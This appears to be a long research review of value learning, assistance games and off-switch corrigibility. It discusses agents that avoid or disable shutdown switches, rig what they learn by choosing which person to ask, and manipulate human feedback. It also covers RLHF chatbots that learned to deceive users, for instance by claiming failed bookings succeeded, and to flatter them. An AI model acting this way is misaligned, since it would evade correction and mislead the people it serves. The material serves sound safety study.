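Averaging is harmless in many problems. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent that can never learn more about its reward function behaves the same if its designers replace all the candidate reward functions with their average. This shortcut doesn't work for the delivery robot because it can learn more.

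The third robot counts a delivery as good if it goes where the user actually wants it. Without her help, it guesses home and is right 60% of the time. Her help makes it right every time, a gain of 0.4, which is the same as the gain from the phone call about the depots.

Christiano also considers robots that leave some of this out. A robot that ignores what the user says will deliver to her home even if she objects, and will still take the detour if she might switch it off. A robot that doesn't foresee that its goal will change may go round in circles, and it has no reason to look for her either.

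Stuart Armstrong's post *Cake, or death!* has an older and deliberately absurd example of the second robot's fault. An agent thinks it equally likely that its right goal is to give people cake or to give them death. It can make one cake or three deaths, and each item of the right kind is worth 1. It can also ask its programmer first which goal is right, with no penalty. If it doesn't ask, it makes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up making one cake or three deaths, which it now values at 0.5 and 1.5. The average is 1, so the agent prefers not to ask. This happens because it ranks what it will do after asking by its present utility function, even though it expects that function to change.

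### Two repairs

Daniel Dewey proposed one repair in 2011, in *Learning What to Value*. As *Value learners & wireheading* describes his rule, the agent looks through every complete history that might follow from an action, including everything it has yet to observe. It scores each history by the utility functions that would be probable if that history came about. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

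Σ_h P(*h* | past, *a*) Σ_U P(*U* | *h*) *U*(*h*),

where *h* is a complete history and *U* a candidate utility function. The faulty agents use P(*U* | past) where Dewey has P(*U* | *h*). They weigh the candidates by what they know now, and Dewey's agent weighs them by what it will know by the end.

In the cake case, this rule scores the history in which the programmer says "cake" entirely by the cake function, for a total of 1. The history in which the programmer says "death" gets 3. Asking is therefore worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for not asking, so the agent asks. The rule itself never changes. What the user wants is now an ordinary fact about the world, like the location of the parcel, so Good's theorem applies again.

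The repair requires the designers to supply a prior over utility functions and a model of how each one would show up in what the agent observes. Christiano warns that a realistic robot could not compute the resulting probabilities, and that the approach raises hard problems about how to combine conflicting preferences. The cake case has one such problem. The agent that doesn't ask makes deaths because it can make three of them, which assumes that one death counts as much as one cake. If each death counted for a third, the agent would value both options at 0.5, and nothing in its evidence would determine how much a death should count relative to a cake. The designers must also keep the agent from shifting the probabilities in a convenient direction by choosing what to ask, because it will do so if it can.

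In the other repair, the robot keeps its goal and learns what people think of its conduct. If someone asked the user whether the robot should avoid her to escape correction, she would say no, and the robot could learn this the same way it learns where she wants her parcels. Christiano notes that the robot is then learning something closer to robust instructions than to human values, since nobody cares about a robot's route for its own sake. He connects this repair with approval-directed agents, which do what their overseer would approve of, and with agents that imitate their user. The value of information still affects what the robot does, but through the user's opinion of what it ought to do.

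This demands less computation, and Christiano thinks it is easier to adapt to machines with limited memory and approximate reasoning. But it depends on people judging the robot's conduct soundly in the cases that come up. It can also fail if the designers only add it to a faulty goal. For example, if they subtract a penalty of 0.3 from the first delivery robot's score whenever it avoids the user, the robot still gets 0.7 for avoiding her and 0.6 for meeting her, so it takes the detour. An agent that chooses entirely by approval does not face this trade-off. Christiano thinks both repairs are workable and at least one is necessary.

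### Making the human a player

Dewey's agent treats people as a source of evidence, but people can also choose what evidence to give, and assistance games model that choice. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the naive plan that assistance games were meant to improve on, which was to infer a reward function from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI system to maximise that reward. Under that plan, people provide all their evidence before the system starts to act.

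*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the alternative as a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive identical payoffs. The reward at each step depends on the state, both their actions, and a parameter θ that only the human observes. The robot has a prior over θ and updates it by watching the human. The robot therefore has the same goal as the third delivery robot, and the human has a reason to make θ easy to infer.

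Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that the human teaches the robot in the solutions to larger versions of the game, and that the robot helps her more when it treats her actions as teaching. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show what can go wrong when the robot doesn't treat them that way. A person and a robot take turns building one of two block shapes, A or B. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person can put the next one beside them or on top. Shape A needs a block beside the stack and none on top. Shape B needs one in each place, in either order.

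Suppose the robot starts out 70% sure of B and assumes that the person builds as if she were alone. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain of B. If she puts it beside the stack, the robot assumes that someone building A would always put it there and someone building B would do so half the time. The odds of A to B become 0.3 to 0.35, so the robot still thinks B is more likely and finishes building B. If the person wants A, she has no move that gets it, even though the robot is trying to help. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, however rational it assumes she is.

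If the robot expects her to teach, the problem goes away. A person who wants B will put her block on top to leave no doubt, so a block beside the stack must mean A. For a class of games like this one, Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning is enough, and that the person can convey any goal whatever the robot believed beforehand. But if she isn't teaching, and casually puts her block at the side when she wants B, the robot will build A. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, found in a related game that strategies relying on such signals can do arbitrarily badly when the human's code and the robot's don't match. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that assumes she is teaching is at least more responsive to what she does, even if the assumption is wrong.

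### Learning and acting in one plan

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that once the human's way of behaving is fixed, the robot's side of an assistance game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, one agent plans while some facts about the situation stay hidden from it. Here the hidden fact is θ. Asking, waiting and working are then all actions in one plan, and the robot compares them by their effect on the same expected total.

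A system that first learns a reward function and then acts on it cannot make these comparisons. Suppose the routes to the user's home and office are the same for the first twenty minutes, and she is in a meeting that ends in twenty minutes. A robot that must learn before it acts waits outside the shop. A robot that plans its learning and acting together sets off and calls her where the routes split, so the delivery arrives twenty minutes sooner. It also asks fewer questions. The first robot may have to ask in advance where to leave the item if nobody answers the door, but the second needs to ask only if that happens. The second can also learn from what she does as they work, such as clearing a space on her desk.

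The gains come from being able to ask at the right time and to do useful work that is safe under every goal the robot still considers possible. Neither requires the robot to act without supervision.

### The off switch as a question

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the same reasoning to whether a robot will let a person switch it off. In their off-switch game, the robot is considering an action that would give the human some utility *U*. The robot does not know *U*, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, for a utility of *U*, or switches the robot off, for 0.

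If she is rational, she allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)] to a robot that shares her goal, and the best it can do without her is max(E[*U*], 0). Its incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0) ≥ 0.

This is Good's inequality applied to the question of whether *U* is positive. Δ is greater than 0 if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

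Suppose the robot wants to cut down a hedge. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the owner will be pleased, for a utility of 5, and a 10% chance that she will be upset, for a utility of −20. If it goes ahead, its expected utility is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. If it waits for her decision, its expected utility is 4.5. Although the robot is fairly confident, it does better to wait, because she will stop it only if cutting down the hedge would upset her.

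The argument depends on the owner's choice carrying information. If the robot thought the switch went off at random, waiting would never be better than the best of its other options. Errors also weaken the incentive to wait. If the owner makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 4.5 − 6.5*e*, which is better than 2.5 as long as she is wrong less than about 31% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that she will be pleased, acting at once is worth 4.75 and waiting is worth 4.95 − 5.15*e*, so it defers only if she is wrong less than about 4% of the time. When it is completely certain, it defers only to someone who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer to someone who makes mistakes, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool.

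They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(*C*).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when its utility rises a little, and *C* is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow her interests. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

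Later work supports the link between uncertainty and deference. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about normal distributions and particular kinds of error, and finds that the robot's choice always depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon treat the human's decision as a message from someone with limited rationality, and conclude that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

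In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers cannot just make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and accomplish less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the answer can no longer change anything

A robot in an assistance game has a reason to learn what people value only while something it could learn about those values would change what it does. It can lose this reason by becoming certain of those values, even without justification.

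*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a programming error. A robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, the programmers got a sign wrong, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ and expects either 2 or 54. That robot is still unsure about θ, but the risky option looks better either way, so nothing the human says about θ can change its choice.

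The faulty robot loses 50 in the 5% of games where θ = 1, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no game is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the human gives. Adding a button that asks the robot to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats that request like any other advice. Carey then supposes that the designers force the robot to obey the button. The human can now order the safe option and shut down any robot that disobeys, which raises the average to 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the places where the button works, it will. Compensating it for the reward it loses by shutting down is no more reliable, since the result depends on whether avoiding the button slightly lowers or raises the robot's reward.

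The theorems about deference do not cover these cases because they assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct, given its evidence. Carey thinks it is unrealistic to rely on this assumption for a shutdown button, which is meant to work when something else has gone wrong. Hadfield-Menell likewise showed later that if the robot's model leaves out something people care about, there is a positive probability that the robot will keep taking worse actions than it should indefinitely.

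A correctly programmed robot may also stop deferring once it has learned what it can by other means. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. In the off-switch game, the owner's decision is the only evidence the robot gets. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, study them, and decide for itself. In the hedge example, if the owner is wrong 10% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 3.85. If the robot can learn from her diary exactly how she would feel, disabling the switch, reading the diary and acting on it is worth 4.5.

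She loses little by this if the robot interprets the diary correctly, but if it doesn't, she has a robot that is confident and wrong. Suppose the diary has left it 99.9% sure that cutting down the hedge will please her, and then she reaches for the switch. Since the robot expects her to do this by mistake one time in ten, its confidence falls only to about 99.1%, and it cuts down the hedge. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to protect itself from the switch before it opens the diary.

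The designers could not prevent this by making the robot believe that it cannot learn her values from observation, because her use of the switch is also an observation. If her actions reveal nothing about what she wants, the robot has no reason to defer to her. A robot of this kind has the same reason to accept correction as it has to learn, and that reason lasts only until the robot thinks it has learned enough. This is tolerable if the designers have got the prior and the model of human behaviour right, but they would want a switch mainly in case they have got either one wrong.

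The incentive is also limited by how far ahead the agent plans. A robot that plans only for this afternoon has no use for the history of a mug it won't move until spring. It won't ask its owner about the mug, even if the owner is moving abroad tomorrow and will be hard to reach. By Good's theorem, the information cannot hurt, but the robot won't give up anything to get it if it affects none of the decisions the robot is considering.

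An agent can also have a reason to learn about people when its goal has nothing to do with human welfare. The robot whose only goal is clear surfaces gains by knowing which things its owner would retrieve from the bin. The incentive claim is therefore too strong if it says that only a benevolent goal gives a planner a reason to learn human values. It also follows that a machine trying to learn what people want is weak evidence that it wants the same thing.

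### A test with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the grid and lose one for each incorrect change. The assistant can do some of the work, such as digging out a foundation, with little knowledge of the plan, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

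Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a simulated human. The assistant easily built a house when it could see the plan. Without the plan, it built essentially none of the house, and the best of several adjusted versions built about 7%. The researchers believe the reward was too noisy. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The game rewarded the assistant for working out what the human wanted, but this did not guarantee that it would learn how.

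One of the adjustments rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain reward by preventing the human from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from choice. One part of a neural network predicts the plan from what has happened so far, and another predicts what the human will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions and pick a good one, and the network learns to imitate the search's choices. The assistant built about 27% of the house. With its help, the simulated human completed 80% of the plan, compared with 71% when building alone, and needed 158 actions instead of 200.

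Laidlaw and colleagues then compared this approach with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, using a more realistic simulated human for both. The imitator built about 3% of the house and AssistanceZero's assistant built 26%. Real people rated the imitator's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's assistant 3.1, and the human expert 4.0. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's assistant than alone. This assistant learned well from corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high, then removed the remaining extra blocks after the person broke one.

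This is good evidence that the approach can work with an enormous number of goals. It is much weaker evidence about Carey's worry, because every plan was a house from a known collection and the rules for scoring it were correct. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model this way, but they sketch how someone might. The messages would be the moves, a second model would play a user with a hidden task, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The more recent *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first learning algorithms proven efficient for games that the same pair plays repeatedly. Lazarski and Fisac's 2026 experiment used only the small block-building task.

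### Planners and predictors

The network in AssistanceZero that infers the human's plan has no incentive to do so in Good's sense. During training, the program has access to the true plan and adjusts the network whenever the network's prediction is wrong. These adjustments make the network better at inferring human intentions, and would do so even if nobody used its predictions to place a block.

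The incentive claim therefore applies to planners, not predictors. A planner that can choose its own evidence will look for information about values only if it expects to gain from having it. A predictor trained on Alice's messages will learn that she hates broccoli if this helps it predict the next message, even if the fact is useful to no one. Unlike the first delivery robot, it can't choose not to learn, but it also can't notice gaps in the messages and ask her about them. The people who train it have to find those gaps and collect the missing data.

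Many current systems combine the two in a way that Dewey's formula does not describe. The training process searches for a network that scores well, and if that network plans at all, its reasons for acting are whichever ones training produced. Defining the training objective as an assistance game does not guarantee that the finished network keeps track of its own uncertainty. AssistanceZero's assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search and let the network choose its actions directly. It was then responding to corrections because training had rewarded doing so, not because it was searching through future moves to work out a correction's value.

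Training can just as easily discourage an agent from asking questions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots, which rewards single replies that people rate highly, discourages clarifying questions because a question rarely looks as helpful as an answer. A chatbot trained this way may guess what a user wants instead of asking, even if it has learned from its data that users often leave out what matters most to them.

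## How an acting agent can bias what it learns

Dewey's rule makes an agent willing to ask what people value, because the rule scores each future by the goals that the evidence in that future would support. But an agent that can choose its evidence scores highest by choosing evidence for a goal that is easy to achieve. The household robot does this, without lying, when it asks about the table as its owner rushes out of the door.

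### Answers the agent can predict

The problem appears in the cake-or-death example when the agent follows Dewey's rule and has worked out that its programmer will say "cake" if asked. As before, it can make one cake or three deaths, and it gives each goal a probability of 50%. If it asks, it will make one cake and count it as 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and make three deaths, which are still worth 1.5 to it, so it chooses not to ask.

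*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes this as an agent letting its present values influence which values it will come to have. The bias can also go the other way. If the agent could make three cakes or one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5, so the agent would give up anything worth less than 1.5 to get the programmer to say "cake". It might ask a leading question, pick the person most likely to agree, or wait until that person is tired. An agent that generalises from simple cases could also pick the case that leads to the rule it wants. For example, people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person than to pushing someone in front of the train. In the extreme, the agent could threaten people or take over the channel that carries their answers.

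The fault lies in how the agent updates. It knows what the programmer will say, but its goals don't change until the programmer says it. Ordinary beliefs don't work this way. Someone who trusts the weather forecast, and is certain that tonight's forecast will predict rain, already expects rain. In general, a Bayesian reasoner's present probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities she might have after seeing the evidence. Armstrong proposes the same requirement for values. For every utility function *u* and every action *a*,

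E[P(*C*(*u*)) | *a*] = P(*C*(*u*)),

where *C*(*u*) means that *u* is the correct utility function. An agent that meets this condition can still learn a great deal from a question. If it has no idea what the programmer will say, the answer will move its probability for cake from 50% to 0% or 100%, and the average remains 50%. But if it is certain that the answer will be "cake", it must value only cake already, and it gains nothing by keeping quiet.

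A reader of *Cake, or death!* reached much the same solution by asking what a "possible world" should include. If a possible world includes what the programmer would say if asked, an agent that can predict the answer already knows which kind of world it is in, so the problem seems to disappear.

The condition still leaves a gap, because some statements mix facts and values. Suppose the agent can make either three of whichever is easy, cake or death, or one of whichever is hard, and will find out which is which before it acts. If it hears nothing more about its goal, it will make three of the easy one, and expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable person tells it that the right goal is the hard one, it will make one of that instead, for a total of 1, so it would rather not hear this. The agent still meets the condition, because the statement favours neither cake nor death and both probabilities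 stay at 50%. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition by requiring the equation to hold given any fact *h* as well, such as "death is easy". He admits that he does not know how to build an agent that satisfies this, and that it may be too strong to be useful.

His alternative is an agent that doesn't care whether its values change. When its designers switch it from utility function *u* to *v*, they also adjust its score by two constants:

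*v* − E(*v* | switch) + E(*u* | no switch).

If the agent expects 5 from its old goal and 2 from its new one, its score after the switch is *v* − 2 + 5, where *v* is what it actually scores under the new goal. It expects this to come to 5, the same as without the switch, so it has no reason to prevent the switch or bring it about. It also has no reason to prepare for the switch, and will sacrifice anything its future goal needs for a tiny gain under its present one. It has no incentive to learn unless the designers add one, and adding one makes it no longer indifferent to the switch.

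### Three kinds of learning process

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues turned these ideas into a general theory. Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so the child will get a reward of 10 if the banker reward function *R*_B turns out to be the right one and 1 if the doctor function *R*_D does.

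In the theory, a learning process ρ is a rule that assigns a probability P(*R* | *h*, ρ) to each reward function *R*, given the agent's complete history *h*. The agent also has a prior ξ over possible environments μ. Here an environment specifies what each parent would say.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles which reward function is right, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns reward functions to environments, such that for every history

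P(*R* | *h*, ρ) = Σ_μ P(*R* | η, μ) P(μ | *h*, ξ).

A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change the reward function that it expects to end up with. Whatever has happened so far, the average

Σ_h P(*h* | past, π, ξ) Σ_R P(*R* | *h*, ρ) *R*

must be the same for every policy π. If some choice of policy changes this average, the process is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

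The child's rule, "do what the parent says", can be any of these, depending on the prior. If the child knows that the parents agree, but thinks "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely answers, the process is uninfluenceable, because the parents' shared opinion is a fact that asking either of them reveals. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

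Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say. Each career then has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. Consider the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother, the banker function becomes certain, so it must be the right one in that environment. If the child asks the father, the doctor function must be the right one in the same environment, and no rule η can give both results.

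### What the biased agents did

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a 4 × 3 grid. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. A pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, is one square north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one square south. The agent loses 0.1 reward every turn. If it asks neither parent, it keeps giving equal weight to the banker and doctor reward functions.

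The researchers compared this agent with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, and treated her answer as correct. They trained both by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each move will lead to in each situation, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup. The best policies and their values were as follows.

| What the agent believes about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Value by its own reckoning | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the comparison agent |
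|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, equally likely on either | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say "banker", the ordinary agent still walks over to ask her and walks back, which takes five turns instead of one. It learns nothing from asking, but it can't count the money at full value until she answers.

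When both parents are sure to say "doctor", the agent avoids hearing their answer. This keeps it undecided, so it can count the money at half value, for a total of 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. By its designers' intended standard, it has wasted a turn and earned nothing.

In the third case the father is closer. Asking him takes three turns in all, and asking the mother takes five. Half the time he disagrees with her, and the agent then collects the wrong object for a true score of −0.3, which lowers the average to 2.45. The agent has chosen the more convenient authority, as a robot might always ask the teenager on the sofa instead of his mother at work. It isn't pushing towards the easier career here, because it doesn't know what either parent will say.

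### Losing by every standard

An agent with a riggable process may even choose a course that is worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" also incurs a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. Asking her is then worse than asking the father under both functions, giving 9 instead of 10 if the banker function is right and 0 instead of 1 if the doctor function is right. The child still asks her, because that leads to becoming a banker with 9, while asking the father leads to becoming a doctor with 1.

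Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind. A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a loss. Without the penalty, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother, although the process is just as riggable. But they also prove that every riggable process has some *relabelling* under which the best policy is certain to lose. A relabelling, such as adding the penalty, replaces the reward functions with others in a consistent linear way and keeps the rules for which evidence supports which function. So a riggable process may be harmless with one set of goals and absurd with another, and a designer who doesn't yet know what people value can't be sure which set the agent will face.

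Unriggability is not enough for safety, either. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. With heads it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins, and with tails it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that swaps the rewards but not the sides. Pressing it doesn't change the expected reward function, since white and black each still have a 50% chance of being the side whose win is rewarded. The process is therefore unriggable. But the agent presses the button, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

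This is another example of the mixed statement. Pressing the button doesn't change the overall probability of each goal, but it changes which goal goes with which coin result. Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015 would rule this out because, if the coin lands heads, the agent's goal is for white to win if it hasn't pressed the button and for black to win if it has.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process behaves like some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This result offers limited reassurance, because the matching process may need strange reward functions. For the child with two independent parents, the right function becomes 1.5 *R*_B − 0.5 *R*_D when both would say "banker", and an even mixture when they would disagree. Averaging over what the other parent might say then gives the correct reward function after every answer.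 Since the matching process leads to the same behaviour, the chess player would still press the button. Being uninfluenceable in this formal sense protects people only if they would accept that the facts defining the goal settle what it should be.

### A goal fixed by what would have happened

The comparison agent in the grid illustrates a way to repair any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an agent told to maximise the reward function in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't influence the function. If it refers to whatever will be there in an hour, the agent can write its own. If it refers to what would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because what it writes isn't evidence of what a person would have written.

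In general, the designers choose a default policy π and define the right reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following it:

P(*R* | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(*h* | π, μ) P(*R* | *h*, ρ).

In the grid, the default policy was to walk east to the mother, but the agent doesn't have to follow it. If the agent already knows what she would say, it goes straight to the right object. Otherwise, it has a reason to ask her, which is to find out.

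Protecting a learning process from rigging requires people to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if humans can modify the process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want the protection must therefore give up the freedom to correct the process later, which they would need most if they had defined it badly. They must also define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking, in terms that a machine can apply. The paper leaves open whether a process could be almost unriggable and still easy to change.

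People who find out what they like by trying it pose a further difficulty. Suppose the robot's goal is what its owner would have wanted if it had never been switched on. If she discovers that she likes having it tidy while she works, that discovery doesn't count, because she wouldn't have made it without the robot. The designers could choose a default policy that includes a short trial, but then they would have to decide beforehand which of the robot's effects on her count as helping her learn and which as pressure.

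### Does an assistance game have this fault?

In an assistance game, the human's reward function is a hidden fact from the start, so the learning process seems uninfluenceable. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that the robot in such a game would still manipulate people. If it could predict and control human behaviour, it could force its owner to confirm that her reward function was one it could easily satisfy.

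Paul Christiano objected in the comments on the post that if the owner's values are fixed before the robot's first action, and her words depend on those values, then the robot is doing ordinary Bayesian updating and can't expect to push the result in either direction. He said he could not construct a Bayesian agent that would behave as Armstrong feared, even with a completely wrong model of people. For example, a robot that wrongly believes people's statements about their preferences are always true must also believe that no pressure could change those statements, so it has no reason to apply any.

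Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, worked through a case in which a robot could give someone heroin. The robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the person likes heroin, which would make the dose worth 5, and a 60% chance that they don't, which would make it worth −5. It also thinks the person will report their preference correctly 80% of the time, with or without the drug. Giving the dose has an expected value of 2 − 3 = −1 and provides no extra information, so the robot doesn't give it.

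Taylor then reconstructed the kind of robot that would give the person heroin. It uses one model to predict what the person will say and a different one to interpret it. The predictive model correctly predicts that anyone who has been given heroin will ask for more. The interpretive model treats the request as 80% reliable evidence of a preference the person had all along, which raises the probability that they like heroin from 40% to about 73%. The robot therefore calculates that the dose is worth about 2.3 and gives it. Taylor said she knew of nobody who had advocated this design as a good way to learn human values.

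Armstrong replied that he didn't need two conflicting models. If the robot assumes that people always act rationally, it can explain the predicted request by supposing that people want heroin exactly when someone forces it on them. Likewise, it would conclude that a person who claims at gunpoint to be perfectly happy enjoys being threatened.

I think Christiano and Taylor are right about the assistance game as its inventors defined it. The parameter θ is part of the environment, so the process is uninfluenceable in the sense of the 2020 paper. Armstrong's gunpoint robot already believes, before it acts, that people like being threatened, so it isn't steering its beliefs towards an easy goal. The robot needs a better model of people, rather than the different way of updating that a riggable process would need.

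The two men were closer to agreeing on whether anyone can build the required model. Christiano doubted it was possible, and Armstrong said he had not seen a decent proposal. Armstrong also suspected that most practical methods, including those based on approval, let the agent's actions affect what it ends up valuing. Those methods treat what people say as the target, without working out what lies behind it.

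### Chatbots that learn from approval

Training a chatbot on its users' ratings is a method of this sort. It makes highly rated replies more common, whether they got their ratings by helping users or by flattering or deceiving them. Theorems about ideal agents don't automatically apply to such systems. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, expect agents to come closer to Bayesian reasoning as they grow more intelligent, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions about neural networks from Bayesian results. Experiments are needed to find out whether approval training has this effect on a real network.

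An early test used simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked to users played by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained it on those ratings and then repeated the process with the new version. There were four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings:

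- In therapy talks, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking requests, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and the users couldn't see this. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did so went on to rate the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
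- In political questions, it learned to agree with the user, however extreme the view.

The original chatbot had behaved almost entirely well, except in some of the advice conversations, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit, by giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. A developer who checked 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones on average.

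Attempts to prevent this did not work well. Adding safety examples throughout training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes left the chatbot with subtler forms of manipulation. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than before training.

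The users' ratings came from language models. Williams and colleagues call the advice setup unrealistic and don't claim that most people would rate replies this way. Their case depends on the weaker assumption that a small minority of users would, and the 2% result makes that assumption worrying.

### How ratings turn into flattery

The milder and better documented fault is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when preference training makes it worse. Developers usually train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which replies people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score well on it while staying close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this adjustment multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where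 *r* is the reply's score and β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring replies.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time. Agreeing scores 1 and correcting the user scores 0. With β = 1, the weight on agreement is 0.3 × 2.72 ≈ 0.82 and the weight on correction stays at 0.7, so the trained chatbot agrees about 54% of the time. If it had agreed 1% of the time at first, the same training would raise this to only 2.7%. Training therefore increases agreement with false claims most where the chatbot was unsure of the facts.

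The average score can mislead, however. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, which is extremely flattering, scores 5. Agreement then scores only 0.5 on average. Gentle training with β = 0.1 lowers the rate of agreement from 30% to 29%. With β = 1, the flattering replies become much more common and raise the rate to about 71%. A developer could therefore see sycophancy fall in a short training run and then rise sharply in a longer one.

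Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt in the scores to the people who compare replies. If those people tend to favour agreement, the reward model will tend to score it higher. In their experiments, such tilts were common, and the chatbot's behaviour shifted in every configuration tested. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level. The penalty won't reduce sycophancy below that level, and it works only against a fault that the developers already know how to detect.

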